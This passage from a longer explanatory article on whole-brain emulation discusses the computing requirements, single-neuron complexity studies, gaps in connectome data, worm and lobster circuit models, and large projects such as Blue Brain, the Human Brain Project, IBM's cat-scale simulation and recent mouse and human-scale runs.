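For the mouse, memory is a tighter limit than speed. One of the largest graphics chips of 2025 could do the arithmetic fast enough, but it had only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to eight of them. The human model would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can do 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In theory that is enough for the human model, though moving data between thousands of chips slows actual simulations.

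The human figure is a rough lower bound for this style of simulation, mainly because it assumes that a human neuron takes no more computation to simulate than a mouse neuron. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that, in one region of the cortex, human neurons have on average 11.6 millimetres of dendrite and rodent neurons 5.5. Longer dendrites have room for more synapses, which account for most of the computation. The estimate also uses only five compartments per neuron, although some detailed models use hundreds, and it omits neuromodulation and the brain's non-neuronal cells. The most important omission for intelligence is long-term plasticity, without which the simulated brain could not form new memories.

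These figures assume that the computer updates every synapse at every time step, so they are not a strict minimum. A program that updated a synapse only when a spike arrived could cut the total by orders of magnitude, at least while most neurons were quiet.

### How much a single neuron computes

If a point neuron did everything a real neuron does, the extra computation needed to simulate shape and channels would be wasted. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested this in 2021 by asking how large an artificial network must be to imitate one detailed neuron. According to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*, they used established equations to calculate a neuron's response to thousands of random inputs, then trained networks of different sizes to predict those responses.

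Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) used a compartmental model of a rat pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. They needed an artificial neural network of five to eight layers to predict its spikes to the millisecond. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model, one hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the cell's branches, where these receptors let nearby synapses reinforce each other.

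In 2026 the same research group extended the comparison to humans. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, an early version of the paper, describe 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. They kept the imitating network the same size, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it predicted each cell's spikes. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't. They turned this into an index of complexity:

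index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

One human cell had an AUC of 0.9928, which gives an index of log₁₀(7.2)/2, or about 0.43. The index averaged 0.38 for the human cells and 0.22 for the rat cells. The total area of a cell's dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. The human cells also had steeper NMDA responses. When the team gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by less.

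The published paper compared human neurons only with rat neurons, and all 24 cells were computer models. Steigman (2026) made a broader claim when announcing the paper for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, writing that human neurons can perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. The differences also look smaller on the original scale, where the two averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. According to *FCI neuron TCNs*, the team's release of its trained networks on Hugging Face, the three-layer network scored above 0.99 on every cell. Whether a neuron "needs" a deeper network depends on how accurate the imitation has to be. The 2026 cells also appear to have had no voltage-sensitive channels in their dendrites, which probably made them easier to copy than the 2021 cell.

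A network can score 0.99 and still make many errors. The test cells fired once a second on average, so 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds were silent. A network that wrongly predicted a spike in 0.5% of those silent milliseconds would produce about five false spikes for every real one.

A neuron that is hard to imitate also doesn't necessarily contain anything like a deep network. Each of the released networks takes up 59 megabytes, about 2,000 times the memory that Zanichelli and colleagues allow for a five-compartment neuron. Anyone who has the equations can simulate the cell with far fewer computing resources than a trained network needs to copy it.

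*What can a neuron compute* (2026) tests a neuron's ability more directly. It introduces a method for tuning the strengths and positions of a simulated rat neuron's synapses, and uses it to train the cell to classify images and sounds. The cell did much better than a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also learned ten-bit parity, the task of reporting whether an odd number of ten inputs are on.

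A unit that compares one weighted sum with a threshold can't do this even for two inputs. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so its threshold *θ* must be above zero. It must come on for either input alone, so the weights *a* and *b* must each exceed *θ*. Then *a* + *b* exceeds 2*θ*, so the unit wrongly comes on when both inputs are on. The detailed neuron could do it because its branches process inputs separately before the cell body combines them. Collapsing the branches or removing their nonlinear responses markedly reduced its performance.

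This shows that a point neuron can lose abilities that a detailed model of the same cell has. It does not show that brains use those abilities, because a computer program chose the synapses and a living neuron might never form the same ones. A few simple units in two layers can also solve the two-input problem. A builder might therefore replace each detailed neuron with a small group of simple ones, but the network would be larger and its connections would no longer match the connectome.

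Experiments on real cells make it more likely that dendrites matter outside models. Scientific American reported that when researchers led by Mark Harnett injected current into the dendrites of human and rodent neurons, much less of the activity reached the cell body in the human cells. In August 2026 Scientific American described a study in *Science* as the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites can compute independently of the cell body. Neither result shows how much dendritic computation an animal needs to behave intelligently.

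### The same circuit at two levels

To test whether such detail matters to a network, modellers have to change only the neurons. In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Brain Science did this with two versions of a model of mouse visual cortex. One had about 52,000 compartmental neurons at its centre, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. The other had the same connections but only point neurons. The researchers tuned both to match recordings from mice, and the two produced similar distributions of firing rates in response to visual patterns.

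That is encouraging for using point neurons, but both versions had been tuned to the recordings, so some agreement was inevitable. The point neurons may also have done worse on comparisons that the researchers did not make. A later study, which Zanichelli and colleagues summarise, compared the detailed version with a different kind of recording, which shows where current enters and leaves cells at each depth of the cortex. The model did not match these recordings at first, but it improved after the researchers adjusted its connections and added feedback from other areas. A point neuron does not extend across depths, so point neurons by themselves cannot predict these recordings.

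A simulation can also lack details about the connections between neurons, which dividing each neuron more finely would not supply. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the fly model's point-neuron constants to 172,433 neurons from another fly's brain and nerve cord. When they stimulated the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, the motor neuron it should have driven stayed silent. In a real fly, electrical junctions connect the two cells, but the wiring diagram shows only 13 chemical synapses between them. The motor neuron fired when the researchers added a connection worth 104 synapses on each side, and at 208 it fired once for every giant fibre spike.

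A second failure was more worrying because the model responded, but in the wrong direction. A fly turns towards the side on which a neuron called DNa02 is active. In the model, stimulating DNa02 increased the drive to the legs on that side, which turned the simulated body the other way. When the researchers gave every neuron a little random background input, the same stimulation correctly reduced the drive, although the effect fell just short of the threshold they had set beforehand. The neurons were equally simple in both cases, so using compartmental neurons in an otherwise silent brain might not have fixed the problem.

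### Whether there is a level below which detail stops mattering

A simulation can leave out fine detail where there is scale separation, meaning that larger-scale behaviour can be modelled without tracking everything at smaller scales. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where this might occur. At synapses, a simple rule for how signals and strengths change might replace the detailed chemistry. Inside cells, the concentration of a substance might be enough, without the movements of its molecules. They think it less likely that a modeller could use small columns of cortex as units instead of single neurons. They cite a 2008 experiment in which stimulating one neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision, so averaging over a whole column could sometimes change what a simulated animal does.

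In 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts at their workshop. Most favoured a level of detail in the range from spiking networks to chemical concentrations, which Sandberg and Bostrom went on to concentrate on. Two thought that coarser models might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes. These were opinions, and no one has since measured how much detail is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

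The single-neuron studies cannot settle how much detail to simulate, because they use a compartmental model as the ground truth. They can show what a simpler model loses by comparison, but researchers need measurements from living tissue to tell whether the compartmental model leaves out something important. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly, where one team could measure the wiring, molecules and activity of the same animal and then remove details from a model one at a time.

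The right level of detail may also depend on how long the simulation has to run, since a model fine enough to reproduce a reflex could be too coarse to reproduce learning. A rule for point neurons can cover the few milliseconds in which a spike passes through a circuit, but learning takes hours or days. In the simplest common learning rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens if the order is reversed. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this rule misses effects that depend on how fast the cells fire or on bursts of spikes, and that some modellers capture these effects by simulating the calcium that enters the synapse.

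## Supplying what the wiring diagram leaves out

Whichever level of detail a modeller chooses, its equations contain numbers that someone has to supply, such as thresholds, synapse strengths and conductances. A connectome provides few of these. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main gaps:

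- Synapse strength and sign. The map shows how many contacts two neurons make and how large the contacts are, but synapses that look alike can behave differently. Some neurons also release both an excitatory and an inhibitory transmitter, as certain cells in the retina do.
- Ion channels. An electron microscope shows a cell's shape but very little about which channels its membrane contains, so the map doesn't reveal how easily the cell fires.
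- Electrical synapses. Many maps capture these incompletely, and the missing ones can leave a simulated neuron silent, as happened with the fly's giant fibre.
- Neuromodulators. These chemicals can drift through the fluid around cells and affect neurons that the sender never touches.
- Ongoing activity. The map comes from dead tissue, so it contains no voltages and no record of which synapses were recently busy.

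### One wiring diagram, two circuits

A circuit of three neurons shows why the gaps matter. A sensory neuron S contacts an output neuron O directly, and also indirectly through a middle neuron M. Suppose the connectome shows ten synapses on each of the three connections, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the unknown total strengths of S→M, S→O and M→O. If each neuron's activity is simply the weighted sum of its inputs, then

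M = *a* × S,  O = *b* × S + *c* × M = (*b* + *ac*) × S

Here are two sets of strengths that fit the same map, with S firing at 10 spikes a second:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | M | O | O after silencing M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First set | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Second set | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The two circuits behave identically for every value of S, so recording all three neurons cannot distinguish them. Recording O gives one equation, *b* + *ac* = 1, for three unknowns. Recording M as well gives *a* = 1, which leaves *b* + *c* = 1 and still allows endlessly many solutions. Modellers call a model under-determined when several solutions fit the data in this way. Silencing M removes its contribution to O, which gives *b* and therefore *c*. In a real brain, M would also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to S, and a long recording might show how closely O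 followed those fluctuations, but only if M fluctuated enough.

The ambiguity matters for intelligence because a new situation, like an experiment, can expose a difference between the two circuits. If an unfamiliar smell excited M to 10 spikes a second without exciting S, O would fire at 2 in the first circuit and 8 in the second. A modeller who had tuned either version to the familiar smells would have had no warning that it might get the new one wrong.

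### Twenty million lobster circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder looked for the same ambiguity in a model of a real circuit. The circuit is a small cluster of neurons that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. It produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order.

They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, each with eight types of membrane conductance, joined by seven inhibitory synapses. They chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Four of the synapses could each take five strengths, from absent to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), and the three synapses onto the third neuron could each take six. They simulated all 5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

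In about 20% of the circuits (4,047,375), the neurons burst in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as cycle length and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, and 452,516 circuits (2.2%) did. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the maximum strength. The seventh, from the second neuron to the third, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of them, and it is also weak in real lobsters. When the team selected 633 circuits that were within 10% of a chosen example on every feature, most synapse strengths still covered the full range.

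This is good news for anyone building a brain, because they may not have to get every number exactly right. But almost 98% of the circuits failed the strict test, even though Prinz and colleagues had selected neurons that behaved realistically on their own, so how the parts were combined mattered. They also point out that many of the circuits that passed might fail if they had to behave correctly under different neuromodulators.

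The generic claim relies on averages, which is a problem if combinations of strengths matter. Suppose a signal has to pass through M alone, so *b* = 0, and the animal needs *ac* = 1. One animal achieves this with *a* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, and another with *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 2. Averaging the two animals gives 1.25 for both strengths, so *ac* is about 1.56 and the averaged circuit responds about 56% too strongly.

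A follow-up, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, started from 100 versions of the lobster circuit with different parameters and similar output. Changing the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changing the neurons' own channels. If other circuits are like this one, a connectome contains the most information about synaptic strengths, which need less precision than the properties of the channels.

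### What a few recordings add

Recordings of activity can narrow down the neuron properties that a wiring diagram leaves out. To find out by how much, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used an artificial "teacher" network in place of a brain. They gave a second network, the "student", the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They then adjusted the properties of the student's neurons until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, and checked its predictions for the others. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from the circuit that drives a larva's movements and one from the circuit that tracks which way an adult is heading.

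Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the rest well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of independent patterns required to describe it, and not on the size of the network. If the activity of a thousand neurons were a mixture of ten patterns, for example, the number of recordings needed would depend on the ten patterns rather than the thousand neurons. Student networks without the connectome failed to predict the unrecorded neurons at all. The wiring was therefore very useful, but only in combination with recordings.

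This task was easier than modeling a real brain, however. The teacher and student were the same sort of network, whereas nobody knows the exact equations for a brain, and a real wiring diagram gives synapse counts instead of strengths. A model that matches a network's activity can also respond incorrectly when a neuron is silenced, as the three-neuron circuit shows.

The properties missing from a wiring diagram can sometimes be inferred by training a network on a task instead of fitting it to recordings. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) describes a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. Training adjusted the unknown properties until the network could perform a specified computation, and the network then predicted the activity of real neurons. This is fair evidence for the model,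 since it was not fitted to that activity. But *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* warns that parameters found this way suit the assumed task and may need refitting for another one.

### The worm since 1986

The worm is the natural place to test whether wiring is enough. White and colleagues published its connections in 1986, including about 600 electrical synapses and 2,000 contacts with muscles. Their map combines different animals, including a larva and an adult male, so it doesn't describe any one worm. It also left a gap in the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, people had filled the gap by assuming, without justification, that certain neurons were typical of others. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms individually. Zanichelli and colleagues report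 that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between hermaphrodites of the same age. These worms presumably all live normally despite the differences, which fits the lobster result.

Simulating the worm has gone more slowly than mapping it. The Asterisk essay *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* argues that the task is now possible, but acknowledges that more than 25 years of attempts have had little success.

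The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011 and aims to create the world's first virtual organism. According to its February 2026 roadmap, the working parts include 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a soft body of about 100,000 particles moving in fluid (OpenWorm, 2026). The neurons are identical, with four kinds of channel that the project borrowed from studies of muscle. Signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back. The roadmap reports that speed, bending and wave frequency come within 15% of a real worm's in runs of 15 milliseconds. A healthy worm crawls at about 0.15 millimetres a second, so it would cover roughly two thousandths of a millimetre in that time, which seems far too little to show that a simulated worm can crawl. The project's tool for checking movement against real worms was also broken at the time.

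Zhao and colleagues (2024) went further with their BAAIWorm model. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons in it, although the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a model of the whole 302-neuron nervous system. Each neuron is divided into many small compartments and has up to 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the others from their functional groups. The neurons drive 96 muscles in a simulated body, and the body's position in a cloud of food changes what the neurons sense. In this closed loop, the worm zigzags towards the food.

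The team adjusted the strengths of the connections to make the activity of pairs of model neurons rise and fall together about as much as it does in pairs of real ones. After fitting, the mean squared error in these correlations was 0.076. Its square root is about 0.28, so the typical error was not small on a scale from −1 to 1. Removing the synapses or the neurons' branches disrupted forward movement, which shows that the network contributes to that movement. The experiment doesn't show that the worm's particular wiring was necessary, because the team deleted connections instead of shuffling them and refitting the model.

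Simeon and colleagues (2024) ignored the biology and trained artificial networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the networks predicted activity accurately for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut one type of network's error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from some 8,400 worms, and the simulation would still include only neural activity, without senses or a body.

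### Comparing the wiring with the signals

Randi and colleagues measured how a signal spreads from one neuron to another across most of the worm's head, which none of these projects did. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active, held each worm still, and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while filming the others. From 113 worms they obtained data on 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met their strict standard for a reliable response. Many pairs joined by a direct synapse met an equally strict standard for no response.

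Then they asked what the wiring would have predicted. They built a model with connection strengths from the connectome and signs from gene expression, stimulated its neurons one by one, and compared the responses with the measured ones. Where the model predicted a large response, the real response did tend to be larger. But across all pairs the *R*² was below zero:

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

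A perfect model scores 1, and a negative score means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Next they let the strengths and signs take whatever values fitted best, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths were part of the problem, though apparently not all of it.

Some of the rest came from signals that bypass the wiring. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can diffuse between cells. The mutants' signals matched the wiring somewhat better than those of normal worms. The neuron RID makes few, weak synapses, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of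 neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, many of them as quickly as pairs joined by synapses.

*Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) reports that the average worm neuron has about 8 partners in the synaptic network and about 79 in a network of possible signals through neuropeptides and related chemicals. These possible signals may not all be active, and in the study, the chemical routes rarely produced large-scale activity by themselves.

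The experiment has weaknesses. The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 millimetres a second, much more slowly than normal ones, and their neurons may have sent signals differently. The wiring model also relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. Even so, errors in the model can't easily explain why some neurons connected by synapses don't respond to each other, or why others respond without any strong path of synapses between them. Randi and colleagues also used their measured signals to predict which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms, and these predictions were more accurate than those based on the wiring.

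Worm models are only beginning to include what the wiring diagram leaves out. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, which is more recent, still omits them. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does stimulate its model neurons one at a time, so readers can compare the results with the measured map. OpenWorm planned to replace its identical neurons with 128 distinct classes by September 2026, and to add sensory feedback and 31,479 peptide–receptor interactions by December.

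The roadmap also sets a threshold in advance, requiring the simulated signals to correlate with Randi and colleagues' map at better than 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 would still account for only a quarter of the variation. The roadmap's example of success for the new neurons is a rise from 0.3 to 0.36, which would miss the threshold. Forty years after the worm's wiring diagram appeared, its simulators have a model that moves towards food and clear targets for a better one, but no model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

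### Turning molecules into parameters

Optimists think that the missing numbers leave physical traces. An ion channel is a protein, and newer microscopy can show which proteins sit where. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, whose 25 authors include the Konrad Kording of the microprocessor study, proposes software to translate such images into parameters, much as a compiler translates a program into instructions for a machine. The work would go as follows:

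1. Researchers stimulate a piece of living tissue, or treat it with drugs, and measure how its synapses and cells respond.
2. They preserve the same piece and photograph its structure and molecules.
3. They train a machine-learning system on many such pairs until it can predict the responses from the pictures. It gives a range of likely values for each parameter, not a single number.
4. They apply the system to tissue whose activity nobody has recorded, and run a simulation with the values it predicts.

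In the three-neuron circuit, this system would estimate *b* and *c* from the molecules at the synapses, without silencing M. The plan is appealing because researchers would only have to learn how the components behave. They could then model circuits too large to record, since imaging is becoming cheaper much faster than recording is improving. Results from the worm are somewhat encouraging. Most of the 53 wireless pairs that Randi and colleagues found have a matching neuropeptide and receptor, so a map of molecules might have revealed connections that the map of synapses missed.

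The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues that all these measurements should come from the same animals, and proposes starting with the worm. Existing worm data are hard to combine because they come from different individuals.

The obstacle is that the training data don't exist. The proposal compares its approach with AlphaFold, but AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from a large standard collection of known shapes. The proposal estimates that it would need paired measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse and cell. It also lists reasons the plan might fail even with the data. A receptor may be present but not work, chemical changes to proteins may escape the microscope or disappear after death, and several sets of parameters might still fit a complete inventory of molecules.

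No one knows how errors in the estimates would add up, either. If every connection in a chain of ten were 10% too strong, the signal at the end would be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as strong as it should be, but random errors in many parallel inputs would largely cancel out.

The proposal names the retina as a good first test because its inputs and outputs are well understood, and states that failure there would mean the whole programme had failed. For the worm, the proposed test is whether molecular data improve predictions beyond what the wiring alone achieves. A fair test would compare three models: one with wiring only, one with molecular data added, and one with the same data assigned to the wrong neurons. Each would predict the effects of silencing particular neurons in worms not used in training. If the model with misassigned data did as well as the one with correct data, the molecular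 data would have added nothing specific to individual neurons.

If all three did badly, the cause could be missing measurements or the wrong equations, and the paper admits that it might not be possible to tell which. Its plan to score predictions separately for synapses, cells and circuits would help. If the software predicted single synapses and cells correctly but the simulated circuit still went wrong, the cause would probably be something that passes between cells and was left out of the model, as neuropeptides were in the worm.

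## Judging the large simulations of mammalian brains

Researchers who model the worm have its wiring diagram but lack most of the other measurements they need. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain. Modellers have nevertheless simulated a piece of rat cortex, the whole cortex of a mouse, and networks with as many neurons as a human brain.

### Blue Brain's piece of rat cortex

Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005. He built upwards from ion channels and got each level working before moving to the next. Waldrop reported in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* (2012) that Markram's team drew on about 20,000 experiments. They had a model of a single neuron by the end of 2005 and a block of about 10,000 connected neurons by 2008.

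The project published its first major result in October 2015. According to Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, the model had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, and represented a piece of cortex the size of a grain of sand, from the region that receives signals from a rat's whiskers. The model left out plasticity, blood vessels and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

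Nobody had mapped the connections in that piece of cortex, so the team had to infer them. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung had earlier explained the principle in a book excerpt, *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, published in Scientific American. Markram followed Peters' Rule, which holds that wherever the output fibre of one cell happens to touch a branch of another, a synapse forms with some fixed probability. Seung noted that researchers had already found violations of the rule and expected many more. A 2021 review, *Building a model of the brain*, describes the 2015 method as an algorithm that reconstructs anatomy and physiology from sparse data.

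The model also had few synapses for its size, about 1,200 per neuron. IBM's 2007 simulation of a rat-sized cortex had 8,000 per neuron. Most of the missing synapses presumably belong to fibres from elsewhere in the brain, which the model did not include.

When the team ran the model, most cells fired sparsely and waves of activity spread through the tissue, although nobody had programmed the waves. Markram also reported that simulating a touch to the whiskers gave the same results as real experiments. These are fair examples of weak emergence, and the whisker result is more impressive because it concerns a response to a stimulus.

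However, we can learn little from the waves about the value of the detail. Frégnac (2021) points out in *How Blue is the Sky?* that other modellers had seen similar waves in large networks, whatever level of biological detail they chose. He also cites a review by Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who concluded that many of the model's details were probably irrelevant to some of its main predictions. Some of the numbers that controlled how easily the network became active came from simple formulas for transmitter release, not from the detailed reconstruction.

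The circuit performed no task. Kevan Martin, a neuroscientist in Zurich, had complained in 2012 that an earlier version received no sensory input, sent no output to other parts of the brain and produced almost no interesting behaviour. Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, said that the 2015 version's complexity "far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured."

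In 2017 Markram's group described the shape of the network mathematically in terms of cliques, groups of neurons in which every cell connects to every other, and cavities, the gaps that the cliques surround. Markram hoped that such patterns would reveal how structure produces function, but Frégnac and others were sceptical. By 2021 the project had moved its end point to 2050. It closed in December 2024 without simulating a human brain.

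### The dispute over the Human Brain Project

In January 2012 Markram presented his plan for the Human Brain Project to the Swiss Academy of Sciences in Bern. He wanted to combine everything known about the brain, from ion channels to the mechanisms of conscious decisions, and to model how circuits give rise to behaviour and cognition. He also expected the work to help researchers understand diseases such as Alzheimer's.

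Many in the audience disliked it. Most of them already used simple model neurons to study abilities such as pattern recognition, and they feared that a very detailed model would be as hard to understand as a brain. Markram answered that modellers who leave out the detail can't be sure their results have anything to do with how the brain works. The critics' fear matters to anyone who wants an explanation of the brain, but a detailed simulation could be intelligent even if nobody understood it. Martin's complaint about the missing behaviour is relevant to whether such a simulation would be intelligent.

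The European Commission chose the project anyway, and it began in 2013. In July 2014 several hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission that criticised the project's narrow approach and its management, and threatened a boycott. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the goal of a large simulation of the human brain radically premature. The project's leadership and scientific programme changed in March 2015. According to Frégnac, a mediator approved a shift towards computing technology that had begun before the project won its funding. He thinks neuroscientists lost trust in the project because they saw it drop the part that had interested them.

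Seung's main criticism was that Markram had no well-defined criterion for success. He wrote that testing whether a simulated brain can pass for a real one is useful only near the end of the work, and that until then builders need some other way to tell whether they are going in the right direction. Frégnac raised the same problem nine years later. He compared the project with the race to the moon, where success was clearly defined as astronauts coming back alive, and could find no equivalent for a simulated brain.

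Defenders replied that the critics had misunderstood the aim. "We're building a facility to build brain models," Markram said in 2011, and he warned that the public would find the result far more boring than they hoped. He said scientists would book it for half a day to test a hypothesis, as they would a telescope or a hospital scanner. In 2009, however, he had told a magazine that he wanted a machine that would talk back to him and search the internet by itself, "Like a Pinocchio" (*The Cat Brain Cliff Notes*, IEEE Spectrum, 2009).

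The reply is a reasonable defence of the funding, because a shared tool can be worth having even if it isn't intelligent. But Seung's objection still applies, because scientists who test a hypothesis on a model need to know how accurate the model is. And if the project was only ever a tool, its results would not show whether a simulated brain would be intelligent.

### The cat that was not a cat

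Markram himself complained about exaggerated claims. In November 2009, four months after his talk in Oxford, a team at IBM led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. According to Modha (2009), it had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses and ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. The simulation represented each neuron as a single point. The team connected the neurons using statistics from studies of cat cortex, and the synapses could change with activity.

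Modha says the cat-scale simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, although the same account also mentions a run at 1/83 of real time. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009) called it "near real-time". Such figures mean little without the firing rate, because each spike adds computation. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that IBM's rat-sized model took 65 seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fired 7.2 times a second. Dividing the 65 seconds by the firing rate gives about nine, and the equivalent figure for the cat-scale model was 643.

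Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. He called the announcement a "scam" and a deception of the public. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* quotes him arguing that his own team could immediately load a network of points onto such a machine, but that this would be a waste of time. He also suggested that the model was less intelligent than an ant.

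Modha had claimed less than the headlines did. He corrected journalists who wrote of a cat's brain, and insisted on the phrase "cat-scale". He wrote that the simulated rat did not sniff cheese and the simulated cat did not chase the rat. He also said that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. His team's prize was for computing, and the work deserved it on those terms.

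Seung thought that Markram's letter had also damaged Markram's own case. Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say that the result resembles a brain, so a critic could ask Markram for the same proof that he demanded from Modha. Markram's neurons were more realistic, but IBM's point neurons also produced travelling waves of activity and switched between active and quiet periods as a sleeping brain does. Neither team had a task on which more realistic neurons could do better.

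### A mouse's cortex and a human number of neurons

The IBM team forecast in 2009 that a human-scale simulation might run at close to real time in 2019. Modha's team reached human scale in 2012 with about 530 billion very simple neurons, but the simulation ran roughly 1,500 times slower than real time. Simulations of detailed neurons have also grown much larger than Blue Brain's first model.

In November 2025 a group from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a model of the whole mouse cortex. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions, according to the website of Neulite, the program that simulates the neurons, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Each neuron consists of hundreds of compartments. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov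 of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that even much smaller simulations with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

Arkhipov also acknowledged that the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and very detailed sensory input. He said that a model of a monkey's brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine, but that running a model does not make it complete or accurate.

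The newest run, from September 2026, has about 10,000 times as many neurons, each modeled much more simply. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using 11.2 million processor cores. They report how efficiently the program used the machine, but not how fast it ran relative to real time. Their model has about twice as many synapses as the 2024 Fudan University model, which had 47.8 trillion.

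Feng and colleagues worked out the wiring from brain scans. They divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks, assigned neurons to each block according to its amount of grey matter, and estimated how strongly the blocks connect using a type of MRI that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres. There are about 400 million ordered pairs of blocks, so even if the scan gave an accurate figure for every pair, it would provide one measurement for every 250,000 synapses. They chose at random which neurons within the blocks to connect.

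One of their methods for saving memory shows how far this wiring is from a real brain's. Instead of storing its synapses, the program can regenerate a neuron's connections from the same random seed each time the neuron fires, and they come out exactly as before. In a test on less than 1% of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of its previous level. The method works only because the synapses are random and never change. If the model learned, each synapse would depend on its own history, and the program would have to store it.

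The researchers left out plasticity because they thought there was too little evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. They compared a normal version of the network with an epileptic one and found steadier firing in the normal one, which they showed by plotting 5,638 neurons from four blocks. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and signals from brain scanners.

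### Size and ability

Spaun, a much smaller model from 2012, did more than any of the newest models, which suggests that size and detail don't by themselves bring ability. Eliasmith's group built it from 2.5 million simplified neurons, as Scientific American notes, and designed it to perform eight tasks. It looked at images of digits and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. It could copy a digit, remember a list, count, and complete a simple pattern of the kind found in intelligence tests.

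| Model | Neurons | Type of neuron | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | Compartmental | Produced waves and responses to simulated whisker touches |
| Spaun, 2012 | 2.5 million | Point | Performed eight tasks |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | about 9 million | Compartmental | Produced resting activity |
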